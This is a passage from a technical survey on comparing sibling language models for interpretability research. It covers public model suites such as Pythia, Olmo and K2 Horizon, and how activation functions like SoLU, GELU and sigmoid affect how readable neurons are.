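Sometimes a pair of models lacks the difference it is named for. The PolyPythias release includes three "weight-seed" models with 160 million parameters, which supposedly share Pythia's data order but start from different weights. Tang and colleagues checked the early checkpoints and found that the random weights differed from the original Pythia's at step 0 but matched them exactly at step 1. Something had reset the weights, so these models differed from Pythia in neither starting weights nor data order.

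The weight-seed models did differ slightly in their optimizer state. An optimizer keeps a running average of past gradients, which it uses to adjust the weights, and this average still contained a gradient from before the reset. By the end of training, the weight-seed models were about as far from the original Pythia as models that had read the data in a different order. Any study that used the weight-seed models to isolate the effect of starting weights was measuring something else. The main PolyPythias runs, which vary both starting weights and data order, don't appear to have this bug. Tang and colleagues checked three of them and found that their starting weights did differ.

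Retraining a model can introduce new differences. Tang and colleagues retrained Pythia 160M from its original seed with a newer version of the training software, and later realised that the two versions lower the learning rate on different schedules. The learning rate reaches its minimum at about step 115,000 in the old version and stays there, but in the new version it reaches the minimum only at the last step, 143,000. They also reran the training with the old software, on 8 GPUs instead of 32. Preferences passed between this rerun and the original only about as well as between models with different data orders.

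A team comparing one new model with public baselines can't rely on copying the published training recipe to rule out other differences. It is much safer to retrain at least one baseline on the same software and hardware as the new model.

### When several things change at once

*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) compared Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, which each use about 1 billion parameters per token. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model with 64 small feed-forward blocks in each layer, and it sends each token through eight of them.

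One of Xu's four tasks was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the park, John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". Xu switched off groups of attention heads, chosen by what they attend to, and measured the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Heads switched off | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those that attend to the previous token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
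| Those that attend to the repeated name (John) | −33 | −32 | +1 |
| Those that attend to the other name (Mary) | +7 | −17 | −18 |

A different group matters most in each model. This is good evidence that a circuit found in one model may not do the same job in another, even if we don't know why the models differ.

Pythia and OLMo differ in training data, architecture and tokenizer, and any of these could explain why their results differ. Xu wrote prompts in which every word is a single token for all three models. This makes the test fairer but can't undo the effects of training with different tokenizers. There is also only one training run of each model, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

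In OLMo, 78% of attention heads attend mainly to the first token of the text, compared with 54% in Pythia. Xu attributes about 20 points of this gap to the training data, reasoning that the two models have the same architecture. But their architectures are alike only in that neither uses a mixture of experts. Xu lists Pythia as a GPT-NeoX design and OLMo as a Llama-style one, so the 20 points can't all be attributed to the data.

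Xu also suggests that mixture-of-experts models rely especially on heads that attend to the previous token, because these heads mattered most to OLMoE on three of the four tasks. OLMo and OLMoE are the closest pair in the study, but OLMoE has seven times as many total parameters, and Xu describes one model's training data as "DCLM" and the other's as only "DCLM-aligned". As a better test, Xu proposes training a mixture-of-experts model on the Pile. This would help separate the effect of the experts from that of the data, especially if the rest of the design matched Pythia's.

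The models also differ in ability, which complicates the results. On a task that required remembering who lives in which city, Pythia scored 49%, OLMo 79% and OLMoE 91%. Switching off heads can lower Pythia's score by at most 49 points, so a smaller drop in Pythia doesn't mean that its heads matter less.

### How to audit a pair

Start by writing down the question, since it determines which differences are part of the effect. Then check the paper or model card:

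- How many tokens did each model train on, how much of that text was distinct, and how many times did the model go through it?
- Did pretraining include instructions, examples of reasoning or text written by other models? Did it include the benchmarks?
- Did either model learn from a teacher, start from another model's weights or result from averaging several runs?
- How many learning rates did the developers try for each design, and how did they choose between them?

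Compare the configuration files line by line:

- Do the tokenizer, number of weights, batch size, numerical precision and learning-rate schedule match?
- Do the software version and the number of chips match? Settings with the same name can work differently in different versions.

Finally, check the logs and checkpoints:

- Did either run restart, spike or stop early?
- Does the conclusion survive matching on steps, on loss and on computation?
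- Are the starting weights the same, or different, as the developers say? Compare them at step 1 as well as step 0.
- Did the models read the data in the order the developers describe? If the data files aren't available, compare which rare tokens' vectors are still unchanged in the earliest checkpoints. Models that have read the same text should have nearly the same list.

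## Which public model suites contain usable siblings?

A public suite is a group of models that a developer trained on a shared recipe and released together. Using one saves researchers from having to train their own siblings, which can take a lot of computing time. Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation*, estimate that training 26 models with 7 to 8 billion parameters took about 170,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips, or roughly 6,500 hours per model. Suites differ in what they hold fixed, so one that works well for studying training data may be useless for studying architecture.

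### Pythia and PolyPythias

Pythia's ordinary and deduplicated versions each come in eight main sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Within a version, every model was trained on the same text in the same order, for 143,000 steps of about 2.1 million tokens each.

Each model in EleutherAI's Pythia suite has 154 checkpoints. One comes from before training, ten come from steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and the rest are 1,000 steps apart. EleutherAI also published the data in training order, so a researcher can look up what a model was trained on between two checkpoints. If a neuron that responds to French text appears between steps 4,000 and 5,000, the researcher can search those 2.1 billion tokens for French and check whether the larger models gained a similar neuron from the same text.

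Biderman and colleagues also trained siblings within the suite specifically for comparison. They took several models from late in training and finished training them on text with masculine pronouns replaced by feminine ones. Each pair of siblings is a single model until the text changes, so differences between them can't come from starting weights or early data.

PolyPythias provides the extra seeds that Pythia lacks, but only up to 410 million parameters. It is the best public source for measuring chance differences between GPT-style models, as long as the team avoids the three faulty "weight-seed" models.

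### Olmo 2 and Olmo 3

Olmo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), comes in sizes of 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, each with a base model and post-trained versions (*Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, 2026). *Olmo 3* describes models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, released with every training stage, checkpoint and data point.

Olmo is most useful for comparing stages of training. According to the model card on FriendliAI's page, the names of the Olmo 3 checkpoints show whether they come from pretraining, midtraining or the final stage on long documents. Ai2 also publishes the model after supervised fine-tuning, after preference training and after reinforcement learning. A team can therefore trace a change to a specific stage rather than to post-training as a whole. For the 7B model, Ai2 also ran reinforcement learning directly on the base model,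 so a team can separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of fine-tuning.

Olmo models of different sizes don't match as well. Olmo 2's developers trained the 7B model on about 4 trillion tokens and the 32B model on about 6 trillion. In Olmo 3, the larger model's midtraining text was a lightly filtered version of the smaller one's, and the larger model's developers merged the results of two midtraining runs, according to *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026). It is therefore better to compare the two sizes using checkpoints from the end of pretraining.

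### DataDecide and open-sci-ref

DataDecide, another Ai2 suite, from 2025, varies the training data. Ai2 built it to test whether small experiments can predict which corpus will produce the best large model. It combines 25 corpora with 14 model sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and uses three seeds for each combination, for a total of 1,050 runs. All three seeds ran to the end at 1 billion parameters, but at smaller sizes the second and third stopped after a quarter of the training.

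Some of the corpora are variants of each other, such as Ai2's Dolma and Dolma without code. Models trained on these variants are closer siblings than models trained on corpora built by different groups. They aren't perfectly matched, because every run at a given size has the same token budget, so a model trained without code gets more of everything else. The budget is about 100 tokens per parameter, so larger models are also trained on more tokens.

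Nezhurina, Franke and colleagues (2025), in *OPEN-SCI-REF 0.01*, trained larger models for longer, using eight corpora and four sizes from 0.13 to 1.7 billion parameters. All the models share a tokenizer and a basic architecture. The main comparisons use models trained on 300 billion tokens. For the three best corpora, the researchers also trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 1 trillion tokens. They released all the intermediate checkpoints.

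The suite contains a few other useful siblings. The 1.3B and 1.7B models have the same number of layers and attention heads and the same residual stream width. They differ only in feed-forward width, which is 5,440 in the 1.3B model and 8,192 in the 1.7B model. The suite also includes versions of the 1.7B model with context windows of 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 tokens.

But the corpora differ in many ways at once. After 1 trillion tokens, the 1.7B model trained on Nemotron-CC-HQ scored 50% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Models trained on two other strong corpora, DCLM and FineWeb-Edu, scored 24% and 26%, about the same as guessing. Nemotron-CC-HQ contains a lot of synthetic text written like instructions, and Nezhurina and colleagues think this taught the model to handle multiple-choice questions. If a team found a circuit for choosing between lettered answers only in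 the Nemotron-CC-HQ model, the likely cause would be the text's format rather than its general quality.

The runs also differ in how much data they repeat. C4, one of the eight corpora, has well under 200 billion tokens, so a 300-billion-token run must repeat much of it, whereas DCLM is large enough to avoid any repetition. The training settings might also favour some corpora, since the researchers tuned them on C4 and FineWeb-Edu at 1.3 billion parameters and then used them for every corpus and model size.

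A finished 300-billion-token model isn't comparable with the 300-billion-token checkpoint of a longer run, even though both were trained on the same amount of text. They differ because the learning rate stays constant for most of a run and falls to zero over the last fifth, when benchmark scores rise quickly.

Results from this suite also show why it is risky to pair siblings from different suites. *open-sci-ref-0.01* (2025) compares its 1.7B models with Hugging Face models of the same size. Both groups trained a model on C4. The open-sci-ref model averaged 54.8% over eight benchmarks and the Hugging Face model 50.6%, although the Hugging Face model was trained on 50 billion more tokens. Within open-sci-ref, changing the corpus from C4 to FineWeb-Edu moved the average by 0.1 points. On this measure, the difference between the two groups' recipes affected scores far more than the difference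 between the two corpora.

### K2 Horizon

The largest of these suites is K2 Horizon, from the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi. MBZUAI (2026), the university that runs the institute, announced it in September 2026 as six fully open models with 0.9 to 375 billion parameters. Only four are close siblings, because the smallest has its own vocabulary and trained on far fewer tokens, and the data mix for the largest changed partway through training.

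The other four models were trained on the same 22 trillion tokens. Three are dense, meaning that they use all their weights for every token. The fourth, 36B-A4B, is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about a seventh as many weights per token as the dense 32B model. For studying sparsity, the small 3.7B model is a closer match to 36B-A4B than the 32B model is. The technical report, *K2-Horizon* (2026), describes the 32B model and 36B-A4B as trained "on the same data with identical settings", but its own list of settings shows several differences between them.

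| | 36B-A4B (sparse) | 32B (dense) | 3.7B (dense) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the same batches as 36B-A4B? | – | No | Yes |
| Peak learning rate | 0.0004 | 0.00015 | 0.0004 |
| Layers | 48 | 64 | 36 |
| Width of residual stream | 2,560 | 5,120 | 2,560 |
| Query heads per layer | 32 | 64 | 32 |
| Parameters used per token, excluding vocabulary | 4.7 billion | 32.2 billion | 3.8 billion |

Even the closer pair can't isolate the effect of the expert feed-forward blocks, because 36B-A4B also has two changes to attention that the dense models lack. One computes part of each attention head's input with 4 of 64 alternative sets of weights, and the other scales the output of attention up or down.

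The 7B and 32B models also trained on identical batches, which makes them a good pair for studying the effect of size. The 7B run was much less stable, though. Its engineers went back to an earlier checkpoint 43 times, compared with 13 times for the 32B run.

K2 Horizon is less suitable for studying how structures first form. Each of its four models has about 70 public checkpoints for more than 22 trillion tokens of training, so the average gap between checkpoints is over 300 billion tokens, which is longer than Pythia's entire training run. The pretraining text also includes instructions and about 10 trillion synthetic tokens, so it differs greatly from ordinary text.

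### The suites side by side

Several other suites vary just one factor. TokSuite has 14 models with different tokenizers. OlmPool consists of the 26 models that Bertsch and colleagues trained, which vary in attention and normalisation. Olmo Hybrid is a version of Olmo 3 7B with three-quarters of the attention layers replaced by recurrent layers, which carry a fixed-size memory along the text. Hubble has pairs of models trained with and without passages that its developers inserted into the training text. MultiBERTs and a set of GPT-2 models from Stanford vary only the seed.

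In the table, "both" means the text and its training order are public, and "text" means the text is public but a researcher may have to reconstruct its order from the training code. Readers can check the suite's release page where a cell is blank.

| Suite | What varies | What stays the same | Parameters | Seeds per arm | Checkpoints per run | Public data | Known problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
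| Pythia | Size, deduplication | Tokenizer, steps, data order within each version | 70M–12B | 1 | 154 | Both | Learning rate varies with size; deduplicated models reread text |
| PolyPythias | Seed | Recipe and corpus | 14M–410M | 10 | 154 | Both | Two unstable runs; three faulty extra models |
| Stanford GPT-2 | Seed | Recipe and corpus | 124M, about 350M | 5 | Hundreds | Text | Read the corpus about 23 times |
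| MultiBERTs | Seed | Recipe and corpus | 110M | 25 | 28, for five runs only | Partly | BERT, not a GPT-style model |
| DataDecide | Corpus, size | Basic architecture, tokenizer, tokens per parameter | 4M–1B | 3 | About 30 | Text | Extra seeds stop early below 1B |
| open-sci-ref | Corpus, size | Basic architecture, tokenizer | 0.13B–1.7B | No repeats in main results | Many | Text | Settings tuned on two corpora; some corpora repeat |
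| Olmo 2 | Training stage, size | Tokenizer, most of the recipe | 1B–32B | 1 | Hundreds | Both | Token counts vary with size; instructions in midtraining |
| Olmo 3 | Training stage, size | Tokenizer, most of the recipe | 7B, 32B | 1 | Hundreds | Both | Midtraining differs between sizes |
| K2 Horizon (four models) | Size, sparsity | Corpus, tokenizer, steps | 3.7B–36B | 1 | 68–70 | Text (pretraining only) | Two data orders; sparse model has other changes |
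| TokSuite | Tokenizer | Architecture, corpus, training budget | About 1B | 1 | | | A fixed budget can't match both tokens and amount of text |
| OlmPool | Attention, normalisation, context length | Data order, tokenizer, learning rate | 7.0B–8.1B | 1, or 2 for four designs | 38 | Text | Only 150 billion tokens; some runs use lower precision |
| Olmo Hybrid | Recurrent layers or attention | Most of the Olmo 3 7B recipe | 7B | 1 | | Text | Midtraining, batch size and head count also differ |
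| Hubble | Inserted passages | Architecture, remaining text | 1B, 8B | 1 | | Text | Insertions are a small share of the text |

The figure of 23 for Stanford's GPT-2 models is the 209 billion training tokens divided by the 9 billion tokens in their corpus. Numbers like these are worth checking in more than one place, because release pages contain mistakes. Ai2's announcement of the OlmPool suite, *OlmPool* (2026), says in one sentence that the models trained on 1 trillion tokens, but the rest of the announcement and the paper both say 140 billion, followed by 10 billion tokens of long documents.

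### Choosing a suite for one question

Suppose a team wants to know whether repetition changes how a model memorises text, and in particular whether the model uses different attention heads and neurons to reproduce a passage it was trained on 64 times than to reproduce one it was trained on once.

The team needs passages repeated different numbers of times, with those numbers chosen at random. Text that recurs naturally on the web includes many software licences, famous quotations and boilerplate, which might be easy to learn even after appearing once. The team also needs a sibling that was never trained on the passages, because a model can often predict the next word of a text it hasn't seen.

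K2 Horizon, TokSuite and OlmPool can't show how repetition in the training data affects memorisation, because the models within each suite were all trained on the same corpus. Olmo Hybrid wasn't designed to vary repetition either. PolyPythias and MultiBERTs could show how much memorisation varies by chance, but neither suite has models trained with more repetition than others.

In both Pythia and Olmo, how often a passage repeats isn't random. Researchers could compare Pythia's ordinary and deduplicated versions at step 98,000, before the deduplicated models begin a second pass through their training data. But the passages that the ordinary model was trained on 64 times are ones that people happened to copy 64 times. Olmo's public data lets researchers count how often a passage occurs, but researchers didn't assign those counts.

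The corpora in DataDecide and open-sci-ref differ in how many duplicates they contain, but also in their sources and filtering. Training for Stanford's GPT-2 models repeated all parts of the corpus about equally. An early checkpoint has been trained on each passage fewer times than a late one, but it has also had less training overall.

Hubble is the best choice. Its developers inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into the training text, repeating each one a randomly chosen number of times, up to 256. They trained a standard model without the insertions and an altered model with them, at two sizes and on two amounts of text, which gives four pairs. Researchers could take passages with different numbers of repeats and switch off components of the altered model to see which ones it needs to recite each passage. Running the same test on the standard sibling would show which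 of those components the model needs for reading any text of that kind.

Here the team can treat each passage as a separate trial, because Hubble's developers chose the number of repeats separately for each passage. The team can't do this when asking whether the insertions changed the model's circuits in general, for example by producing more induction heads, because each pair has only one training run per arm. The inserted passages may also be too small a part of the training text to have such an effect.

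The team would probably have to train its own models to study a corpus that is repetitive throughout. For example, it could train some small models for one pass over 10 billion tokens and others for ten passes over 1 billion of those tokens, with several seeds for each group. The second group would also see less varied text, which is unavoidable when repeating text within a fixed number of training tokens.

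### Where siblings are scarce

Public suites are good for studying training data and tokenizers at around 1 billion parameters, attention and normalisation at 7 billion, and random seeds below half a billion. Nearly all of them include checkpoints for comparing the same model at different stages of training.

Very few large models have repeated training runs. OlmPool has two runs for each of four designs, which is enough to show that chance still matters at 7 billion parameters. Bertsch and colleagues found that changing only the starting weights could shift a model's score by up to 58% of the range across all 26 models on tests with short inputs, and by up to 17% on tests with long inputs. A team that compares two of these models using its own measurement won't know in advance whether chance will affect the result about as much as it did on the short-input tests or the long-input ones.

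Public checkpoints from separate reinforcement-learning stages are also scarce, because many developers publish only a base model and a finished chat model. Olmo is the main exception, and K2 Horizon may become another. Its developers started from one checkpoint of the 375B model and used reinforcement learning to train five specialists, including one for search and one for scientific reasoning. If the weights of each specialist are public, the five would be siblings that differ in what they were rewarded for. However, few academic groups could run models of that size. No suite in the table repeats a reinforcement-learning stage with many seeds.

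Activation functions have the poorest coverage, because no suite in the table includes models with different ones. BERT, GPT-2 and Pythia all use GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, while open-sci-ref, Olmo and K2 Horizon use SwiGLU. The closest pair found is probably Pythia 1.4B and the 1.3B open-sci-ref model trained on the Pile. Both have 24 layers and a residual stream of width 2,048, and both were trained on about 300 billion tokens of the same corpus with the same tokenizer. But they differ in the number of attention heads, the normalisation inside attention, the arrangement of the blocks within each layer, the batch size and the learning-rate schedule, and the peak learning rate is about twenty times higher in the open-sci-ref model. Any of these differences could affect what the neurons learn, so researchers who study activation functions have mostly had to train their own siblings.

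## What do models with different activation functions show?

An activation function takes a neuron's pre-activation, the weighted sum of its inputs, and sets how much of the neuron's fixed output vector goes into the residual stream. Here is what four functions do to the same pre-activations:

| Pre-activation | ReLU | GELU | Sigmoid | Softplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
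| −1 | 0 | −0.16 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.95 | 0.88 | 2.13 |

GELU multiplies the pre-activation by the probability that a draw from a standard normal distribution falls below it. This gives the curve a shallow dip, so its output is lower at −1 than at −2. Sigmoid maps every number to a value between 0 and 1, and softplus is a smooth version of ReLU that approaches zero without reaching it.

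The choice of activation function also affects what it means for a neuron to fire. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) counts a neuron as firing when its activation is positive. By that rule, a sigmoid or softplus neuron fires on every token.

### Why one neuron responds to unrelated things

Polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, seem to be common. According to *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, GPT-4 wrote short explanations for 307,000 neurons in GPT-2. The explanations captured more than half the variation in activity for only 5,203 of the neurons, or 1.7%. Some of the others may have a single meaning that GPT-4 missed.

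Superposition, the packing of more features into a layer than it has dimensions, would explain polysemantic neurons. Suppose a layer has four neurons and the model has to represent six features. Four neurons form six pairs, so each feature can have its own pair. French text might activate neurons 1 and 2, semicolons 1 and 3, and legal citations 1 and 4. Neuron 1 responds to three unrelated things, but the pair still identifies the feature.

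This code can become ambiguous when features occur together. If all four neurons are active, the cause could be the features on pairs 1–2 and 3–4, or those on 1–3 and 2–4. But if each feature appears independently on 1% of tokens, two or more coincide on only about one token in 700. The model can therefore represent two extra features with only occasional ambiguity.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that small networks store features in superposition when trained on artificial data with known features. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models.

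An activation function acts on each neuron separately, which creates some pressure during training to line up features with individual neurons. A different function might increase that pressure.

### SoLU

Anthropic tested this idea in 2022. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced GELU with a function that makes the neurons in a layer compete. GELU is close to x × sigmoid(1.7x). Their softmax linear unit, or SoLU, swaps the sigmoid for a softmax, which turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1:

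SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x), where softmax(x)ᵢ = exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

The paper gives three examples, with rounded results:

SoLU(4, 1, 4, 1) ≈ (2, 0, 2, 0)

SoLU(4, 0, 0, 0) ≈ (4, 0, 0, 0)

SoLU(1, 1, 1, 1) = (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼)

In the first example, the large values push the small ones towards zero. The other two show why SoLU should discourage superposition. A feature with its own neuron passes through almost unchanged, while a feature spread evenly over four neurons shrinks to a quarter of its strength.

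SoLU alone made neurons look much more interpretable, but the models performed like ordinary ones 30–50% smaller. The researchers recovered the lost performance by adding a LayerNorm after SoLU. LayerNorm subtracts the average of a list of numbers and divides by their standard deviation, so if all the numbers have shrunk by the same factor, it restores them to normal size. With it, SoLU models ranging from 1 layer to 64 layers (about 50 billion parameters) performed like baseline models between 0.95 and 1.05 times their size.

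Elhage and colleagues then compared neurons from SoLU and baseline models with 1, 16, 24, 40 and 64 layers, taking 60 neurons from each model. For each neuron, one of the authors spent a minute or two looking at about 20 text snippets that strongly activated it. The neuron counted as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. The authors didn't know which model a neuron came from when rating it.

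In models with up to 40 layers, the share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% to about 60%. At 64 layers it rose only from 33% to 42%. The standard error of the difference between two samples of 60 neurons is:

√(0.35 × 0.65 / 60 + 0.60 × 0.40 / 60) ≈ 0.09

A gain of 25 points is therefore nearly three standard errors, while the 9-point gain at 64 layers is only about one. The smaller gain at 64 layers may not be a real weakening, since it is only about 1.6 standard errors below the 25-point average across the four smaller sizes. The researchers suggest that neurons in larger models may represent more sophisticated concepts, which a rater is less likely to recognise in two minutes, but the difference might also come from the choice of neurons.

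This standard error reflects only the variation from the choice of neurons. The team trained one model per arm at each size, so it couldn't measure variation between training runs. The gain was consistent across four separately trained pairs, which is somewhat reassuring, because large differences between runs would probably have made the gain vary more from pair to pair.

### What the extra LayerNorm might hide

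The SoLU models differ from the baseline in both activation function and LayerNorm. To separate the two effects, the team trained a 16-layer model with the LayerNorm but without SoLU. Its share of interpretable neurons was about halfway between those of the baseline and the SoLU model. LayerNorm alone may therefore explain part of the gain, but 60 neurons are too few to tell how much. The difference from either model is about 12 percentage points, or roughly 1.4 standard errors.

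LayerNorm also complicates what the ratings mean. The softmax divides every entry in the list by the same total, and LayerNorm cancels any such common factor:

LN(SoLU(x)) = LN(x × exp(x))

The softmax total therefore changes the activations the raters saw, which came from before the LayerNorm, but not what the rest of the network receives. A feature spread over many neurons can look negligible before the LayerNorm and return to full size after it.

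Elhage and colleagues found signs of this in a neuron that responds to "left" and "right", especially in descriptions of body parts. One author sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fitted this pattern. Among weak activations, unrelated examples were much more common after the LayerNorm than before it. This was an informal check on one neuron, and the author knew which examples were which.

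The researchers later warned that they had become more pessimistic about their rating method. The strongest examples show only what a neuron responds to when it is very active, and it may respond to other things when it is less active. They now consider the method a poor guide for experiments that aim to create neurons with one meaning. It is especially risky for SoLU because SoLU was designed to clean up strong activations. One rater, who was less willing to ignore weak activations, marked only about 20% of baseline neurons as interpretable, compared with about 40% for the other two raters. All three marked about 60% of SoLU neurons as interpretable.

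The team still learned a lot about neurons from the SoLU models. In the one-layer model, for example, they found a neuron for base64, a way of encoding data as text. Its output weights raised the probability of the jumbled letters in such text, which confirmed what the snippets suggested. The team had made almost no progress on early-layer neurons in ordinary models, but understood many in SoLU models.

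*Softmax Linear Units* also reports moderate evidence for superposition, because performance fell when SoLU discouraged superposition and recovered when LayerNorm allowed it again. But LayerNorm may have restored performance simply by making training work better, which is why the researchers first added it.

*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a review, describes SoLU transformers as uncommon. Many researchers instead leave the architecture unchanged and look for features with sparse autoencoders. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) traces the use of sparse autoencoders to work on superposition.

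### Choosing functions that preserve order

In September 2026, Oskin studied which mathematical properties of an activation function make a neuron's weights a good guide to what activates it, rather than trying to discourage superposition. The baseline is Oskin's eight small GPT-2 runs, which use GELU, and the other arms match them in size, training text and number of steps.

Each activation function tests the effect of a particular property. GELU can reverse the order of two pre-activations, because the larger one sometimes gives the smaller output. Sigmoid and softplus always preserve order, but only sigmoid's output has an upper limit, so comparing them tests whether that limit matters. ReLU never reverses order, but it discards information by giving all negative pre-activations the same output.

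The set-operator arm has neurons with two sigmoid inputs, A and B. Each neuron computes A × B, roughly "A and B", and A × (1 − B), roughly "A and not B". Each product has its own output vector. These layers have half as many neurons, to keep the number of parameters the same.

| Arm | Runs that trained properly | Accuracy on LAMBADA (%) | Readability score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GELU | 5 of 8 | 24.8–27.4 | 33.6–38.4 |
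| Sigmoid | 5 of 8 | 24.3–27.4 | 66.6–71.1 |
| Softplus | 8 of 8 | 22.4–26.9 | 71.2–74.8 |
| Set operators | 8 of 8 | 23.4–27.4 | 68.5–72.0 |
| ReLU | Not stated | 20.8–21.9 | 75.6–79.5 |

LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. The ranges cover only the runs that trained properly. Oskin doesn't state the number of ReLU runs, but lists three different percentages of inactive neurons for them, which implies at least three runs.

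Every sigmoid run scored far above every GELU run on readability. If the activation function made no difference, all five sigmoid runs would outscore all five GELU runs only once in 252 times. The sigmoid models also used about as many independent directions in their early layers as the GELU models, so they did not become readable by collapsing into fewer directions, as some of Oskin's failed runs had.

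The arms also differ in other ways, though. All the new arms apply a sigmoid or set operations to the values that attention gathers, while the GELU baseline does not. The set-operator arm also had an extra training objective for how each layer's prediction should relate to the final prediction, and Oskin trained no version without that objective.

A further difference is a small term in the sigmoid arm's training loss, which rewards neurons for outputs near 0 or 1:

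extra loss = 0.003 × average of v(1 − v)

Here v is a neuron's output. Oskin trained an "unshaped sigmoid" arm without this term, and it matched the ordinary sigmoid arm on the main measurements, so the term doesn't explain the higher readability. The term may have affected other internals, since attention supplied 25% of the components carrying a typical prediction in the arm with the term and 46% in the arm without it.

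### What the readability score measures

To compute the score, Oskin inserted each of 512 common tokens into the same position in 16 texts and averaged the resulting inputs to each feed-forward block. Multiplying these averages by a neuron's input weights predicts which tokens will activate it most. Oskin then inserted the tokens into 16 other texts, recorded the neuron's activations, and checked how many of the predicted top tokens were correct.

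There are two reasonable ways to choose a neuron's actual top tokens. One averages the activations, so a token that causes a huge response in one text can rank highly. The other ranks tokens within each text and averages the ranks, which favours consistency. The readability scores in the table use ranks. With average activations, and after a correction for lucky guesses, the results were:

| Arm | Top 8 tokens (%) | Top 256 tokens (%) |
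|---|---|---|
| GELU | 58.9 | −9.5 |
| Sigmoid | 78.0 | 82.4 |
| Softplus | 80.0 | 82.4 |
| Set operators | 78.8 | 82.8 |

The negative score means GELU weights predicted the longer list worse than guessing would. The other three arms did about as well as possible. Even two separate sets of texts agreed on a sigmoid neuron's actual top tokens only 79.2% of the time for the short list and 81.6% for the long one.

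The similar results for sigmoid and softplus suggest that an upper limit on the output doesn't matter much. Whether ReLU is the most readable arm depends on the scoring method. It has the highest score when Oskin uses ranks, but in a separate test with average activations and 256 candidate tokens, it scored 51.3% on the top 8, below GELU's 59.8% and sigmoid's 74.3%.

Oskin attributes GELU's poor score to the dip in its curve. About 60% of the baseline's pre-activations fell below −0.75, where GELU's output rises as its input falls. To test this explanation, Oskin took pre-activations from a trained GELU model and changed only the function applied to them before averaging. Predictions of the top 8 tokens from the average pre-activations were about 67% accurate with GELU, 96% with softplus and 99% with sigmoid.

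Attention and all the weights stayed the same, so this is good evidence that the function itself affects the score. It also shows that the score can rise a lot without any change in what the network has learned. An order-preserving function makes rankings easier to predict almost by definition.

The reversed part of GELU's curve also covers a narrow range of outputs, from 0 down to about −0.17. A list of 256 tokens includes many that barely affect the neuron, and getting their order wrong may not matter much. But *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) found that certain neurons use this part of the curve to distinguish very similar inputs that differ grammatically.

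That finding fits Oskin's explanation that ReLU performs worse because it discards useful information below zero. ReLU's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was about 10% higher than the other arms', and its LAMBADA accuracy was lower than that of every properly trained run in those arms. Poor tuning might also have contributed, since all the arms used the same learning rate.

### Readable neurons that are harder to edit

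Oskin also tested whether readable neurons are easier to change. One edit strengthened the connection between an existing neuron and a chosen token. The edit could raise the token's score much more in the sigmoid and softplus models than in the GELU models, though the test covered only two or three runs per arm.

Installing a new association was harder. Oskin set a spare neuron's input weights to respond to one token and its output weights to promote another. An edit counted as successful if it put the second token in the model's top ten predictions after the first, did not promote it elsewhere, and increased prediction error by less than 10%.

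| Arm | Plain edit | With correction | With threshold | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU | 25% | 32% | 75% | 67% |
| Sigmoid | 1% | 6% | 4% | 33% |
| Softplus | 0% | 9% | 1% | 27% |
| ReLU | 1% | 16% | 8% | 36% |
| Set operators | 0% | 5% | 6% | 33% |

A sigmoid neuron outputs 0.5 when its pre-activation is zero, so it promotes the new token everywhere. The correction subtracts this constant by adjusting other neurons in the layer, and the threshold lowers the edited neuron's pre-activation when the first token is absent. GELU needs only the threshold, because its output is slightly negative just below zero, which suppresses the new token where it doesn't belong. This dip makes the edit easier, although it also makes GELU neurons harder to read. ReLU can switch off completely, but its neurons produce much weaker outputs, so the edit has to drive them harder and does more damage.

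### Is the computation simpler?

Both studies found that the activation function changes how readable neurons are, but each used a measure that favours its own design. Anthropic's raters looked at strong activations, which SoLU makes cleaner. Oskin scored how well the weights predict the order of tokens, and order-preserving functions keep tokens in that predicted order. A model could improve on either measure without the computation behind its answers becoming any simpler.

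Oskin counted the components involved in a sample of confident predictions, which gives some evidence about the computation itself. A component is either a neuron or one channel of an attention head's output. The table gives the median count for each arm. The GELU model has 46,080 components in total.

| Components | GELU | Sigmoid | Softplus | ReLU | Set operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| That supply 90% of the net push towards the predicted token | 53 | 34 | 36 | 32 | 36 |
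| Found by also tracing what feeds them | 736 | 99 | 123 | 182 | 120 |
| Whose removal changes the prediction | 13 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| That can produce the prediction on their own | 8 | 12 | 10 | 13 | 21 |

GELU predictions depend on more components on the first three measures but need the fewest on the last. That measure keeps a small set of components at the position of the prediction, switches off all the others there, and checks whether the model still predicts the same token. The search for these sets may miss smaller ones, and it failed more often in some arms than in others, so the last row is less certain than it looks. The tracing in the second row is also limited, because it misses more than half of the sigmoid model's components, compared with a third of GELU's.

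If removing four components makes a prediction fail, the prediction might have a simple mechanism, or it might just have fewer backups. The GELU model may need more removals because spare components can take over, which would also fit its small self-sufficient sets.

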